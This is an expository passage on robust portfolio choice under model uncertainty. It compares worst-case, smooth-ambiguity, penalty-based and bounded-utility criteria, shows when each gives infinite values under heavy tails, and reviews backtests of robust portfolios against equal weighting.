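Critics object that the worst-case rule uses only the bottom of the range. In the example with expected returns from 2% to 14%, raising the top of the range to 30% would leave the robust share at 0.5. A logarithmic investor who considered every return between 2% and 14% equally likely would do best with a constant share of 2, the same as someone certain of 8%, because growth is linear in the expected return. Aversion to ambiguity therefore accounts for the whole reduction from 2 to 0.5. If the true return is 14%, the robust investor's wealth grows at 6.5% a year, whereas a share of 3.5 would have given 24.5%.

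Defenders reply that the size of the set is a choice. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the set describes how a person ranks bets, and it need not contain every model that could be true. An investor who finds a share of 0.5 too cautious can use a narrower range. With the same 43 years of data, a range of one standard error either side of 8% starts at 4.9% instead of 2%. The robust share is then 1.23, and the growth given up for protection falls from 4.5 to 1.2 percentage points a year. The range can also change with experience. In the model in *Robust Portfolio and Dynamic Disaster Risk* (Maenhout, Shang and Xing, 2025), investors become more pessimistic after a disaster and expect the next one sooner.

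This reply answers the charge that the rule is always too cautious, but the investor must still justify the range. The investor can estimate a standard error from data, but has to judge how many standard errors to allow for. An investor who holds a share of 0.5 could be using a range that starts at 2%, or could have γ = 4 and no doubts, so the share alone is not enough to identify the explanation.

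Market prices are not much help either. Aboussalah calculates how much doubt would make a robust logarithmic investor unwilling to trade at the average level of the VIX, an index of expected stock volatility derived from option prices. With returns from 1990 to 2026 as the reference model, the required radius is about five times the no-trade threshold. With a century of returns, it is 1.3 times the threshold, although the gap between the VIX and the prices consistent with holding stock is then not statistically significant. Both radii exceed the threshold, so the investor would hold no stock, and this kind of doubt cannot explain the average VIX for an investor who still owns shares.

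The reply works best when the worst case changes gradually with the size of the set, as it does when the set is a range of expected returns. A smaller relative-entropy ball does not help the investor with exponential utility and normally distributed gains. That investor has to change the shape of the set, change the utility function, or use a criterion less strict than the worst case.

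## Which changes keep the problem finite, and at what price?

If every risky position has a worst-case expected utility of −∞, the investor can change the objective, the utility function, the model set or the assets. Most other objectives in the literature do not help, because they still begin with an expected utility under each model. Changing one of the other three does help, but the investor then has to choose a limit that cannot be inferred from data, and that limit can determine the portfolio.

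### Averaging over the models

A Bayesian investor gives each model a weight and maximises the weighted average of the expected utilities. If a position has an expected utility of −∞ under any model with positive weight, the average is also −∞, however small the weight. If the position also has an expected utility of +∞ under another such model, the average is undefined.

Averaging over the models can help when every model gives a finite value but the values have no lower limit. For example, one unit of the earlier asset, which gains ½ + Z per unit, has a worst-case score of −∞ over all tail indices α with 1 < α ≤ 3. If the investor weights the indices in proportion to α − 1, so that those near 1 get very little weight, the average expected disutility is 0.75 and the average expected utility is about 0.05, slightly better than cash. With equal weights, the average is −∞. More data would not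 change this, because Bayes' rule multiplies the weights near α = 1 by a likelihood that may be tiny but is never zero.

Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, set out the case for averaging. They object that the minimax rule is extremely pessimistic in every situation and does not use the evidence about which outcomes are plausible. A strict Bayesian has no robustness problem, since the weights already express everything the investor believes. But Watson and Holmes also quote Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, two founders of the Bayesian approach, who both conceded that people hold such beliefs only vaguely. In the example above, a vague belief about indices near 1 is enough to leave the sign of the score undetermined.

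### Smooth ambiguity aversion

The best-known compromise between averaging and the worst case comes from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. Their investor also gives each model P a weight μ(P), but maximises

Σ μ(P) · φ(E_P[U(W)]),

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is Bayesian averaging. If φ is concave, the investor dislikes positions whose expected utility varies a lot from one model to another. The weights describe what the investor believes and φ describes the investor's attitude to ambiguity, whereas a maxmin investor's model set mixes the two. As aversion to ambiguity grows without limit, the criterion approaches the worst case over the models with positive weight.

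An increasing concave function on the whole line lies below a rising straight line, so φ falls to −∞ as expected utility does. If a position has an expected utility of −∞ under even one model with positive weight, its score is therefore still −∞. A φ that is bounded below would avoid this, but it would have to be convex somewhere, and the investor would seek ambiguity over that range.

Smooth ambiguity aversion can return the value to −∞ after averaging has made it finite. With weights proportional to α − 1, one unit of the asset had an average expected utility of 0.05. Suppose instead that ambiguity aversion is constant, with φ(x) = −exp(−x/ξ). Near α = 1, expected disutility is about 1/(2(α − 1)). The term exp(disutility/ξ) then grows too fast for the weights to offset, so the average of φ over the models is −∞ for every positive ξ.

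The theory avoids this problem because, in the working-paper version, Klibanoff and colleagues (2002) prove their theorem for acts with finitely many outcomes, whose expected utility is always finite. Their theorem also requires preferences over bets on which model is right. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) derive the criterion from preferences over ordinary acts only.

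### Mixing the worst case with the best

The α-maxmin rule scores a strategy by

(1 − η) · inf E_P[U(W)] + η · sup E_P[U(W)],

where the infimum and supremum run over the model set. The usual letter for the weight on the best case is α, but η avoids confusion with the tail index. In the rule's favour, people in experiments differ in their attitudes to ambiguity.

The rule works well for a range of expected returns. The logarithmic investor with a volatility of 20% and a range from 2% to 14% held a share of 0.5 under the worst case. With η = ¼, the investor acts as if the expected return were 5% and holds a share of 1.25. With η = ½, the share is 2, the same as without doubts.

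Mixing the worst and best cases, with weight η on the best, does not remove an infinite worst case. If the best case is finite, the score is −∞ for any η below 1. If the best case is +∞, the score is ∞ − ∞. For example, suppose the investor has linear disutility from losses and square-root utility from gains. A model with bounded gains and losses of tail index 0.8 then gives an expected utility of −∞, and a model with bounded losses and gains of tail index 0.4 gives +∞. The investor needs a convention to score such positions. Setting ∞ − ∞ to −∞ gives them their worst-case value, while setting it to +∞ gives them their best-case value.

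*α-robust utility maximization with intractable claims* gives assumptions that keep the current version of the rule finite. Its investor trades in a complete market and will also receive a payment, such as an inheritance, whose distribution is known but whose relation to the market is not. The model set contains every possible dependence between the two. Suppose trading leaves the investor with 100 or 200 at even odds, and the payment is 0 or 100 at even odds. In the worst case both are low together, and in the best case they offset each other, so the total is always 200. With exponential utility and a = 0.01, the position is worth as much as a sure 157 in the worst case, 200 in the best, and 176 when the two cases get equal weight (η = ½). These values must be finite because the payment is bounded, wealth from trading cannot be negative, and utility is a weighted sum of exponential utilities.

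### A penalty instead of a fixed set

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed letting the adversary choose any model Q, but charging for its distance from the reference model P. The investor scores a strategy by

inf over Q of { E_Q[U] + θ D(Q|P) },

where D is relative entropy and a larger θ means more trust in P. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty* lists these "multiplier preferences" beside "constraint preferences", which use a fixed set of models, and describes both as expressing a dislike of not knowing the probability distribution.

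The infimum has a simple formula. Let M = E_P[exp(−U/θ)] and suppose that M is finite. Define a model Q* by

dQ*/dP = exp(−U/θ)/M,

which makes outcomes with low utility more likely. Taking logarithms gives U = −θ log M − θ log(dQ*/dP). Substituting this into the objective, we get

E_Q[U] + θ D(Q|P) = −θ log M + θ D(Q|Q*).

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*. The score is therefore

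−θ log E_P[exp(−U/θ)].

Watson and Holmes derive the same worst model for a relative-entropy ball and state that M must be finite. If M is infinite, the score is −∞, by the same construction that gave an infinite worst case over the ball. The worst case over a ball of any radius and the score under a penalty with large enough θ are both finite exactly when exp(λU⁻) has a finite mean for some positive λ, so replacing the ball with a penalty does not solve the problem. The penalty also cannot repair a bad reference model, because the adversary can choose P itself with zero penalty, so the score never exceeds E_P[U].

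With logarithmic utility, exp(−U/θ) equals W^(−1/θ), and the score becomes

−θ log E_P[W^(−1/θ)].

Maximising this is the same as minimising E_P[W^(−1/θ)], which is what an investor with power utility and γ = 1 + 1/θ does. *Exploring Recursive Utility* states the correspondence in reverse. For γ above 1, 1/(γ − 1) acts as a penalty on entropy, and logarithmic utility is the limit as γ falls to 1.

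The next table applies this to the Black–Scholes market with an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and to a one-period investment entirely in a stock with Student-t log-returns.

| Penalty θ | Equivalent γ | Share in the Black–Scholes market | Fully invested, Student-t log-return |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (full trust) | 1 | 2.00 | finite |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.98 | −∞ |
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | −∞ |
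| 1/3 | 4 | 0.50 | −∞ |

In the last column, E_P[W^(−1/θ)] is the moment-generating function of the log-return at −1/θ. It is infinite at every finite θ if the log-return has a Student-t distribution. The same doubt about the model barely changes the share in one market but lowers the score in the other from a finite number to −∞. Keeping 1% in cash would make the score finite again, as it does for power utility.

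Exponential utility fares worse. Even with normal gains, every non-zero position scores −∞ at every finite θ, as it did over every relative-entropy ball.

A different penalty can avoid this. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, also consider a penalty of θ times ½E_P[(dQ/dP − 1)²], a chi-squared distance that they call the Gini index. Provided utility never exceeds its mean by more than θ, the score is then

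E_P[U] − Var_P(U)/(2θ).

This is finite for the exponential investor with normal gains. With a mean of 5, a standard deviation of 20, a = 0.01, starting wealth 0 and θ = 1, the best holding is about 0.63 units, worth as much as a sure gain of 1.6. Without doubts, the best holding was 1.25 units, worth a sure gain of 3.1. To get a finite answer, the investor gives up protection against power laws, since every model with a power-law tail is infinitely far from a normal one on this measure. The investor also gives up a form of consistency. Watson and Holmes prove that relative entropy is the only divergence of its family for which updating the worst model on two batches of data in turn gives the same result as using all the data at once.

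### Separating ambiguity from misspecification

Hansen and Sargent's penalty starts from one reference model, while the worst-case rule starts from a set and assumes that the truth is in it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues combine the two. Their decision maker has a set 𝒫 of "structured" models, each with some scientific or economic motivation, and suspects that all of them are wrong. Other models Q are "unstructured": they have no motivation of their own and serve only to test how badly a decision could turn out. With relative entropy, the criterion is

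min over Q of { E_Q[U] + θ · min over P in 𝒫 of D(Q|P) }.

A model costs the adversary nothing if it belongs to 𝒫, and more the further it lies from the nearest member. Exchanging the two minima gives

min over P in 𝒫 of { −θ log E_P[exp(−U/θ)] }.

The outer minimum accounts for ambiguity, and the formula inside it accounts for misspecification. If θ is infinite, the investor ignores misspecification and the criterion is ordinary maxmin. If 𝒫 contains one model, the criterion is Hansen and Sargent's.

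In the Black–Scholes market, the logarithmic investor held a share of 2 without doubts about the model, 0.5 with expected returns ranging from 2% to 14%, and 1 with the single estimate of 8% and a penalty of θ = 1. An investor with both the range and the penalty holds 0.25. This share guarantees growth of 0.375% a year across the structured models, and growth is 1.9% if the expected return is 8%.

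Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues derive the criterion from two rankings of acts. The first reflects what the decision maker can justify. It places one act above another only if the first act does at least as well whichever structured model the evaluation starts from, so it leaves many pairs unranked. The second ranking governs actual choices and must be complete. An axiom called caution links the two by requiring the decision maker to choose a sure act over a risky one whenever the first ranking cannot support the risky one. Dropping caution allows milder ways of combining the structured models, including a version of smooth ambiguity aversion with a misspecification penalty inside it. In that version, a model's weight can express the belief that it is the best available approximation, rather than the probability that it is true.

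They also show that Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms cannot express a fear of misspecification, because certainty-independence would force the decision maker to trust the structured models fully. The weaker axiom they use lets the ranking of two acts change when the decision maker mixes both with a larger share of a sure prospect, but not when the share stays the same and only the sure prospect changes.

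None of this makes an infinite problem finite. The score is −∞ if exp(−U/θ) has an infinite mean under even one structured model, and with exponential utility, a single normal model is enough to cause this. The axioms require utility to be unbounded above and below, and the theorem avoids infinite values only because it is limited to acts with finitely many outcomes, as is Klibanoff and colleagues' result.

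### Ignoring the extremes

Some objectives are finite because they exclude the tails. Watson and Holmes describe a trimmed average, which discards a fixed percentage of the best and worst outcomes, and a rule that uses only one quantile, for which the economist Marzena Rostek gave axioms in 2010. Both are insensitive to errors in the far tail.

An investor can exploit that insensitivity without meaning to. Suppose a strategy gains 1 with probability 99.6% and loses a million otherwise. Its trimmed average, which drops the best and worst 0.5% of outcomes, is 1, and doubling the position doubles it. The average loss over only the worst 1% of outcomes, known as conditional value at risk, would include the large losses, but it is infinite whenever the expected loss is infinite.

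### Utility with a lower limit

If utility is bounded below, expected disutility is finite under every model, and the investor does not need to know anything about the tails of the distributions. But an increasing concave function on the whole real line is never bounded below, so to get a bound the investor must either forbid debt or give up concavity.

Forbidding debt is the more common choice. Guan and colleagues do this, and give W/(1 + W) as one example of a bounded, concave utility. A gentler change to power utility is to add a constant k to wealth, which could represent income that market losses cannot reduce. For γ = 3, utility becomes −1/(2(W + k)²), and its lowest value is −50 if k is a tenth of initial wealth and −5,000 if k is a hundredth. An investor gets the same limits by keeping 10% or 1% of initial wealth in cash.

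The drawback of a bounded utility is that the investor has to say how bad ruin is. With utility W/(1 + W), where W is wealth in multiples of a current 100,000, an investor would accept a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything in return for 20 cents. The same investor would accept a 49% chance of ruin if the other outcome were wealth of more than 5 million. Some investors may agree with those trades, which are at least easier to think about than the tail of a distribution beyond the range of the data.

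Putting a floor under utility while still allowing debt can be much more dangerous. Under the utility function with linear disutility and square-root gains, any position in the asset with tail index 0.8 has an expected utility of −∞, so the investor avoids the asset. If utility cannot fall below −1,000, however, expected disutility cannot exceed 500, because half of the outcomes are losses. Expected utility from gains still grows like the square root of the position. At 32,000 units, total expected utility is already above that of cash, and it rises without limit from there, so no finite position is optimal.

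Even where a best strategy exists, proofs are harder without concavity. Carassus and Ferhoune note that an earlier theorem for utility bounded above required the investor's positions to come from a discrete set.

### Cutting off the losses

An investor can also keep the utility function and assume that losses never exceed some level L. Watson and Holmes argue that this is reasonable for almost all applied problems. They suggest that in finance the limit could be an arbitrarily large number, such as the GDP of the United States. They add that anyone who works from simulated outcomes has already assumed a limit.

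Consider an investor whose disutility from a loss x is e^x and who faces no loss with a probability of 99%. With the remaining 1%, the loss has density 3x⁻⁴ from 1 upwards, a power law with index 3. Without a limit, expected disutility is infinite. If the investor leaves out losses above L, the bad outcomes contribute

0.01 · ∫ 3x⁻⁴ e^x dx, taken from 1 to L.

The investor could instead count every loss above L as a loss of exactly L, which adds 0.01 · L⁻³ · e^L. The table shows both versions. The last column gives the sure loss the investor would accept to avoid the risk when losses above L are left out.

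| Limit L | Chance of a larger loss | Contribution, larger losses left out | Contribution, larger losses counted as L | Sure loss equivalent to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 1 in 800,000 | 116 | 722 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 1 in 12.5 million | 27 trillion | 442 trillion | 30.9 |

The average loss is 0.015 in every row. The investor would pay about ten times that to avoid the risk with L = 10, and about two thousand times with L = 50. The three limits differ only in how they treat events with a chance of less than 1 in 100,000, and no plausible record of losses could show which one is right. At L = 50, even the choice between leaving out losses above L and counting them as L changes the contribution sixteenfold.

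If disutility were x, the expected loss would be 0.01485 with L = 10 and 0.014994 with L = 50. A cap is harmless when the answer converges as the cap rises, which an investor can check by doubling the cap. Otherwise, the answer depends mainly on the cap. Capping losses at US GDP, roughly 30 trillion dollars, does not protect an investor with exponential utility, because even if a is only one millionth per dollar, the disutility of such a loss is e to the power of 30 million.

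Watson and Holmes are right that a simulation imposes a limit, but that limit is the largest loss drawn, which tends to rise with the number of draws. Kruse and colleagues, who developed their tailored divergences partly to avoid truncation, object that the truncation level "always remains somewhat arbitrary" and that the truncated problem is awkward to solve numerically. The first objection also applies to the upper limits on variance that keep expected utility finite for Bayesian investors with CRRA utility.

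### Moment limits on the model set

An investor can limit how heavy the tails in the model set may be, instead of limiting losses. The investor chooses functions f₁, …, f_n and admits every model under which each function has an expected value of at most 1. Bartl (2019), in *Exponential Utility Maximization under Model Uncertainty for Unbounded Endowments*, suggests such sets for investors with few data. Bartl proves that if there is no arbitrage, an investor with exponential utility has a best strategy for these sets, whether or not the value of the problem is finite.

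For the value of risky positions to be finite, the functions have to grow as fast as disutility. A limit on the variance is not enough for exponential utility, because it admits Student-t distributions. Suppose the investor instead requires

E[exp(0.02·|G|)] ≤ 1.5,

where G is the gain on one unit of the asset. The normal model with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 20 meets this condition, with a value of 1.44. By Jensen's inequality, an investor with a = 0.01 and starting wealth 0 who holds one unit has an expected disutility of at most √1.5, or 1.22, under every model in the set. For two units the bound is 1.5. Above two units there is no bound, because the set contains models in which the probability of a loss falls too slowly. If the investor also requires a mean gain of at least 3, a small enough purchase is better than cash under every model.

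A moment limit therefore works as a position limit. The 0.02 in the exponent makes two units the largest position with a finite score, and 0.01 would make it one unit. The investor cannot get the 0.02 from data, because without further assumptions data give no useful upper bound on the mean of exp(0.02·|G|).

Theorists often assume moment limits anyway, as Blanchard and Carassus do. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, Hansen and Marinacci (2016) give a more general reason to restrict the set of models. They argue that if a decision maker allows for too many kinds of misspecification, the analysis may be of little use. This is a good reason to impose some limit, but it does not show which limit to choose.

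### Buying a floor

Options can limit losses by contract, so the investor does not have to assume a limit. A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike. If the investor with γ = 3 puts all wealth into a stock whose log-return has a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 20%, expected utility is −∞. If the investor also buys a one-year put on each share, with a strike at half the current price, wealth cannot fall much below half its starting value, and utility cannot fall much below −2. Keeping half of wealth in cash would give the same floor but give up half of the stock's gains.

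The fair price of the puts under this model is about 0.03 per 100 of stock. That is more than a hundred times their fair price under normal log-returns with the same mean and standard deviation, so a buyer who fears heavy tails may find them cheap when sellers price them with the normal model. The protection also depends on the seller being able to pay after the market has halved.

In *Utility Maximisation with Model-Independent Constraints*, Cox and Hernandez-Hernandez (2026) study an investor who maximises expected utility under some models but must keep wealth above a floor whatever happens. They imagine a trader whose manager does not share the trader's model and values the trader's options at their "intrinsic value", the least they can be made to yield under any model. For a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price called the strike, the intrinsic value is the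 share price minus the strike, or zero if that is negative.

A simple trading rule secures that amount. Suppose the strike is 100, the share price is 120 and the interest rate is zero. A trader who holds the call sells a share short at 120 and buys it back if the price falls to 100. If it does, the short sale has gained 20 and the trader still has the call. If it never does, the call and the short sale together yield 20 at the end, however high the price is. The trader can therefore follow any strategy until wealth reaches the floor, then switch to this rule.

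The floor restricts what the trader can do in the meantime. If a trader with 10 may not fall below zero and pays 8 for a call with the strike at the current price, only 2 remains to absorb trading losses, because the call's intrinsic value is zero. Cox and Hernandez-Hernandez also assume that prices move continuously. If the price can jump, wealth may fall far below the floor before the trader can stop.

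Protecting a short seller is much harder. A put seller can set aside the strike price and be sure of paying, but a call seller may owe any amount. When the share can reach any price, the intrinsic value of a sold call is minus the share price, because only holding a share covers the obligation under every model. A call seller who insisted on being covered under every model would charge nearly the price of the share. Bartl proves a related result for sellers with exponential utility. As their risk aversion grows, the lowest price at which they would take on an obligation rises to the cost of covering it under every model, which he describes as typically "extremely high".

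## Do robust portfolios do better on real data?

Robust portfolios often do better on past returns than portfolios built as if the estimated returns were exact. However, simple rules often do just as well, and few tests separate the benefit of robustness from the benefit of holding less risk. In a typical backtest, a researcher estimates each portfolio from a window of past returns, records what it earns over the next period, then moves the window forward and repeats. Most of these tests measure protection against errors in expected returns, not against heavy tails.

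### A Merton investor who doubts the prior

In *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections*, Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues (2025) study an investor who trades continuously while learning about growth rates. The investor estimates a prior distribution for the growth rates from past returns and treats volatilities as known. An adversary can shift this prior once, within a Wasserstein ball. They consider standard robust control too pessimistic because it lets the adversary choose a new worst case at every instant.

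The real-data test uses companies in the S&P 500 from 2017 to 2024. Each run draws 20 stocks at random, estimates the inputs from the previous five years and trades from January 2022. The test compares the robust investor with an otherwise identical investor who has no doubts about the model, a robust-control investor, and two robust mean-variance portfolios that change their weights monthly. It measures performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of returns.

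The robust investor generally has higher Sharpe ratios than the investor without doubts and the robust-control investor. Its average ratio is also higher than that of the robust mean-variance portfolios, though their results are more consistent. Blanchet and colleagues show the real-data results only as histograms, without averages. They do not mention trading costs or compare the strategies with equal weighting. They also give the robust-control investor the ball size calculated for the robust investor, which they acknowledge is not the best size for robust control.

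All the runs cover the same three years, so drawing more sets of stocks cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the period. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated over three years has a standard error of about 1/√3, or 0.58.

The results are less favourable in simulations. In eight artificial markets with 100 runs each, doubting the prior raises the average Sharpe ratio by 0.005 to 0.020, from starting values of 0.72 to 2.13. Both robust mean-variance portfolios have a higher average Sharpe ratio than the robust Merton investor in six of the eight markets.

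### Equal weighting as a benchmark

Equal weighting, which requires no estimates, has been a standard benchmark since DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared it with 14 optimising models on seven datasets in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009). None of the models was consistently better than equal weighting in Sharpe ratio, certainty equivalent (the sure return an investor would accept instead) or turnover. The losses from estimation error exceeded the gains from optimal diversification. They calculated that with 25 assets, mean-variance optimisation would need about 3,000 months of data to do better than equal weighting.

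*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeats the test with data up to 2023. It uses six datasets, a 120-month estimation window, monthly rebalancing and trading costs of 0.5%. The table shows monthly Sharpe ratios for some of the rules on four of the datasets.

| Rule | S&P sectors | US industries | Countries | US size and value portfolios |
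|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.219 | 0.221 | 0.092 | 0.189 |
| Mean-variance | 0.140 | 0.065 | 0.044 | 0.263 |
| Mean-variance, no short sales | 0.248 | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.219 |
| Minimum variance | 0.184 | 0.214 | 0.148 | 0.299 |

Across 12 rules and six datasets, Gelmini and Uberti found 19 cases in which a rule had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights at the 10% level, compared with five in the original study. They think higher market volatility probably explains the increase. Chance alone would produce about seven such cases in 72 comparisons. No rule won on every dataset. Shortening the window to 60 months reduced the number of wins, and using all past data increased it.

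Portfolio rules that estimate fewer quantities can do better. *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market* (2025) reports that Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek showed in 2012 that two rules based only on estimated volatilities or reward-to-risk ratios beat equal weights, even after trading costs. None of the rules in these comparisons maximises a worst case, but they are benchmarks that a robust portfolio has to beat.

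### Robustness or lower risk?

Garlappi, Uppal and Wang (2007), in *Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty*, applied the worst-case criterion to expected returns within a confidence region around the estimated values. If the region covers all assets jointly and there is no safe asset, the robust portfolio is a weighted average of the ordinary mean-variance portfolio and the minimum-variance portfolio, which ignores expected returns. The larger the region, the more weight the minimum-variance portfolio gets.

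They tested this rule on eight international stock indices from January 1970 to July 2001, with a 120-month window. The robust portfolio had a higher average return and a lower variance than the ordinary one. But *Portfolio Optimization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Kellerer, 2019) notes that the minimum-variance portfolio had the highest average return and the lowest variance of all. The robust portfolio therefore improved by moving towards the minimum-variance portfolio, which an investor could have held without any worst-case calculation.

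Kellerer repeated the test with other windows, periods and levels of risk aversion, and with German stocks. Allowing for ambiguity could still improve on the ordinary mean-variance portfolio, but minimum variance and equal weighting beat the robust rule in most applications.

The Sharpe ratio removes only some of the effect of lower risk. Moving part of a portfolio into cash or borrowing less reduces its average excess return and its standard deviation in the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same. In the earlier example, with an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, the ordinary share of 2 and the robust share of 0.5 both have a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, although their growth rates differ greatly. Moving into less volatile stocks, however, can change the ratio.

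This makes Blanchet and colleagues' result hard to interpret. Doubting the prior reduces average leverage from about 7 to 5, which would not change the Sharpe ratio if all positions shrank by the same proportion. But the limit on short sales also binds less often, in about 40% of trades instead of 70%, so the mix of stocks changes too. A more risk-averse investor who did not doubt the prior might have gained as much, but Blanchet and colleagues do not test this.

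*Sparsity Regularized and Robust Mean Variance Portfolio Selection Under Ellipsoidal Uncertainty* (2026) isolates the robustness term more directly. It compares the robust and non-robust versions of each rule on the same 215 rebalancing dates, using daily returns on 100 US portfolios from July 2004 to June 2026 and a 252-day window. The robust version has a higher Sharpe ratio and a higher average return in most settings. Even here, the robustness term may help by changing how concentrated the portfolio is.

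Jiahao Chen (2026), in *Wasserstein penalisation as an endogenous breadth constraint in penalised mean-variance portfolio selection*, tests for this directly. The investor cannot sell short and chooses weights φ that maximise

mean − λ · variance − √δ · |φ|,

where λ measures risk aversion, δ sets the size of the model set and |φ| is the length of the weight vector. Since the weights add up to one, 1/|φ|² measures the effective number of stocks. Now compare the robust portfolio with any other whose |φ| is no larger. If the other had a higher mean-variance score, it would also have a higher penalised score, and the robust portfolio would not be optimal. The robust portfolio is therefore an ordinary mean-variance portfolio with a limit on concentration.

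Chen uses 14 overlapping panels of 255 Chinese stocks between March 2018 and January 2024, a 60-day window and a five-day holding period. The table gives the robust portfolio's advantage in average daily return, in hundredths of a percentage point. These figures are not adjusted for risk.

| Compared with | δ = 0.000001 | δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | +29.8 | +24.6 |
| Ordinary mean-variance | −0.6 | −5.3 |
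| Ordinary mean-variance, same concentration | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The zeros in the last row follow from the mathematics. The advantage over equal weights is significant in seven of the 14 panels, but it does not last. At the smaller δ, it falls from 50 hundredths of a point a day between March 2018 and October 2020 to about −5 hundredths between June 2021 and January 2024.

An investor cannot know in advance how concentrated the robust portfolio will be, so Chen also limits an ordinary portfolio to the robust portfolio's past concentration. On six panels with a ten-day holding period, this limit recovers about five sixths of the robust portfolio's gain over equal weights at the smaller δ and about three quarters at the larger. The rest, 7 to 11 hundredths of a point a day, comes from adjusting concentration to current data. Fixed concentration limits recover much less.

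Chen's equivalence does not apply to the exact Wasserstein problem, in which robustness also changes the risk measure and the required return. On the same data, the exact version's portfolio holds the equivalent of 31 stocks instead of seven, and at the smaller δ it beats equal weights by 0.11 points a day instead of 0.46.

### Choosing the size of the model set

One way to choose the set of market models is to use a confidence region. For expected returns, four times as much data halves the region's width, but Kellerer notes that the degree of ambiguity in Garlappi and colleagues' rule is still subjective.

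A Wasserstein ball that contains the whole return distribution with high confidence is much harder to obtain. *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) gives the standard result that, with K assets and n observations, the radius shrinks like n^(−1/K) when K is above 2. With 25 assets, halving the radius would take about 34 million times as much data. The result also assumes light tails, so it does not help an investor who is unsure whether the tails are light.

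Blanchet and colleagues set a weaker requirement, choosing the smallest ball that, with 95% confidence, contains at least one prior that would lead to the truly optimal policy. Its radius shrinks at the rate 1/√n, regardless of the number of stocks. But the confidence level is accurate only for large n, and their simulations estimate the prior from only ten observations of each growth rate. They also assume that growth rates stay within fixed limits. In the simulations, moderate changes to the ball's calculated size make little difference to average utility, while very large balls lower it. For the robust-control investor, every increase in size makes the result worse.

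Cross-validation instead chooses the size that performs best on data not used to estimate the portfolio. *Sampler-Robust Optimization under Generative Models* (2026) uses 100 observations to choose the size and another 100 to test the result. If an extreme event has a 1 in 1,000 probability per observation, there is a 90% chance that it doesn't appear in the 100 observations used to choose the size.

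*A Composite Bayesian Risk–Distributionally Robust Optimization Model for Stochastic Programming* (2026) uses the previous 36 months of data to choose settings for a portfolio of 30 US industries. The test begins in January 2020, and the 36 months before that included nothing like March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell 12% in a day.

Markets also change. *The Gibbs Posterior and Parametric Portfolio Choice* (Lamoureux, 2026) finds that, for US stocks from 1955 to 2024, adjusting portfolio weights for characteristics such as size and momentum brought large gains before 2001 and none afterwards. Lamoureux therefore avoids cross-validation and chooses how far to trust the data by weighing the precision of the estimates against their numerical instability. This method needs no separate validation data, but it still relies on the future resembling the estimation period.

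The size δ can matter a great deal. In Chen's earlier subperiod, raising δ from 0.000001 to 0.001 reduces the advantage over equal weights from 0.50 to 0.12 points a day. In the later subperiod, every value of δ gives a small loss.

### What a backtest cannot show

Protection against an extreme event looks wasteful in data that don't include one. Suppose the safe rate is zero and a stock has an expected return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20% between crashes, with a crash that halves its price once a century on average. A logarithmic investor who ignores crashes puts 2 times their wealth in the stock, while one who allows for them puts in 1.5 times.

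| Share in stock | Sharpe ratio without a crash | Growth without a crash | Growth allowing for crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 8.0% | −∞ |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 7.5% | 6.1% |

A 20-year record has an 82% chance of containing no crash, and a three-year record has a 97% chance. In a record without a crash, the share that leads to ruin grows faster on average and has the same Sharpe ratio. Cross-validation would also tend to favour that share, and so would tend to choose a model set without crashes. A 20-year record that does contain a crash makes crashes look five times as common as they are.

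Some researchers deliberately test portfolios on a different kind of period from the one used to estimate them. *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) estimates portfolios of 23 assets from 2021, a year of strong recovery, and tests them on 2022, a year of market stress. At the strictest setting, the best version of its new method and the best Wasserstein portfolio have similar average costs. The change in market conditions makes this a harder test than usual, but 2022 had no one-day fall like that of October 1987.

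Many of the tests also use criteria that are always finite on a finite record. The sample variance of any list of returns is finite, so a mean-variance backtest cannot reveal an expected utility of −∞. Simulating heavy tails does not necessarily help. Chen draws simulated returns from a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and finds the same ranking of the rules, but that distribution also has finite variance.

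A backtest can miss the risk of ruin that the leveraged investors in Blanchet and colleagues face. With leverage of 5 and daily trading, a loss of a fifth on their positions between two trades would wipe out their wealth. Even if expected utility is −∞, average utility in the backtest stays finite unless one of the runs ends in ruin.

Researchers can instead use a fitted model to calculate the value of protection, as *Tail Risk and Robust Portfolio Decisions* does for jumps. They don't need to wait for a crash, but the result depends on the jump probabilities and sizes they assume, which are what the investor doubts.
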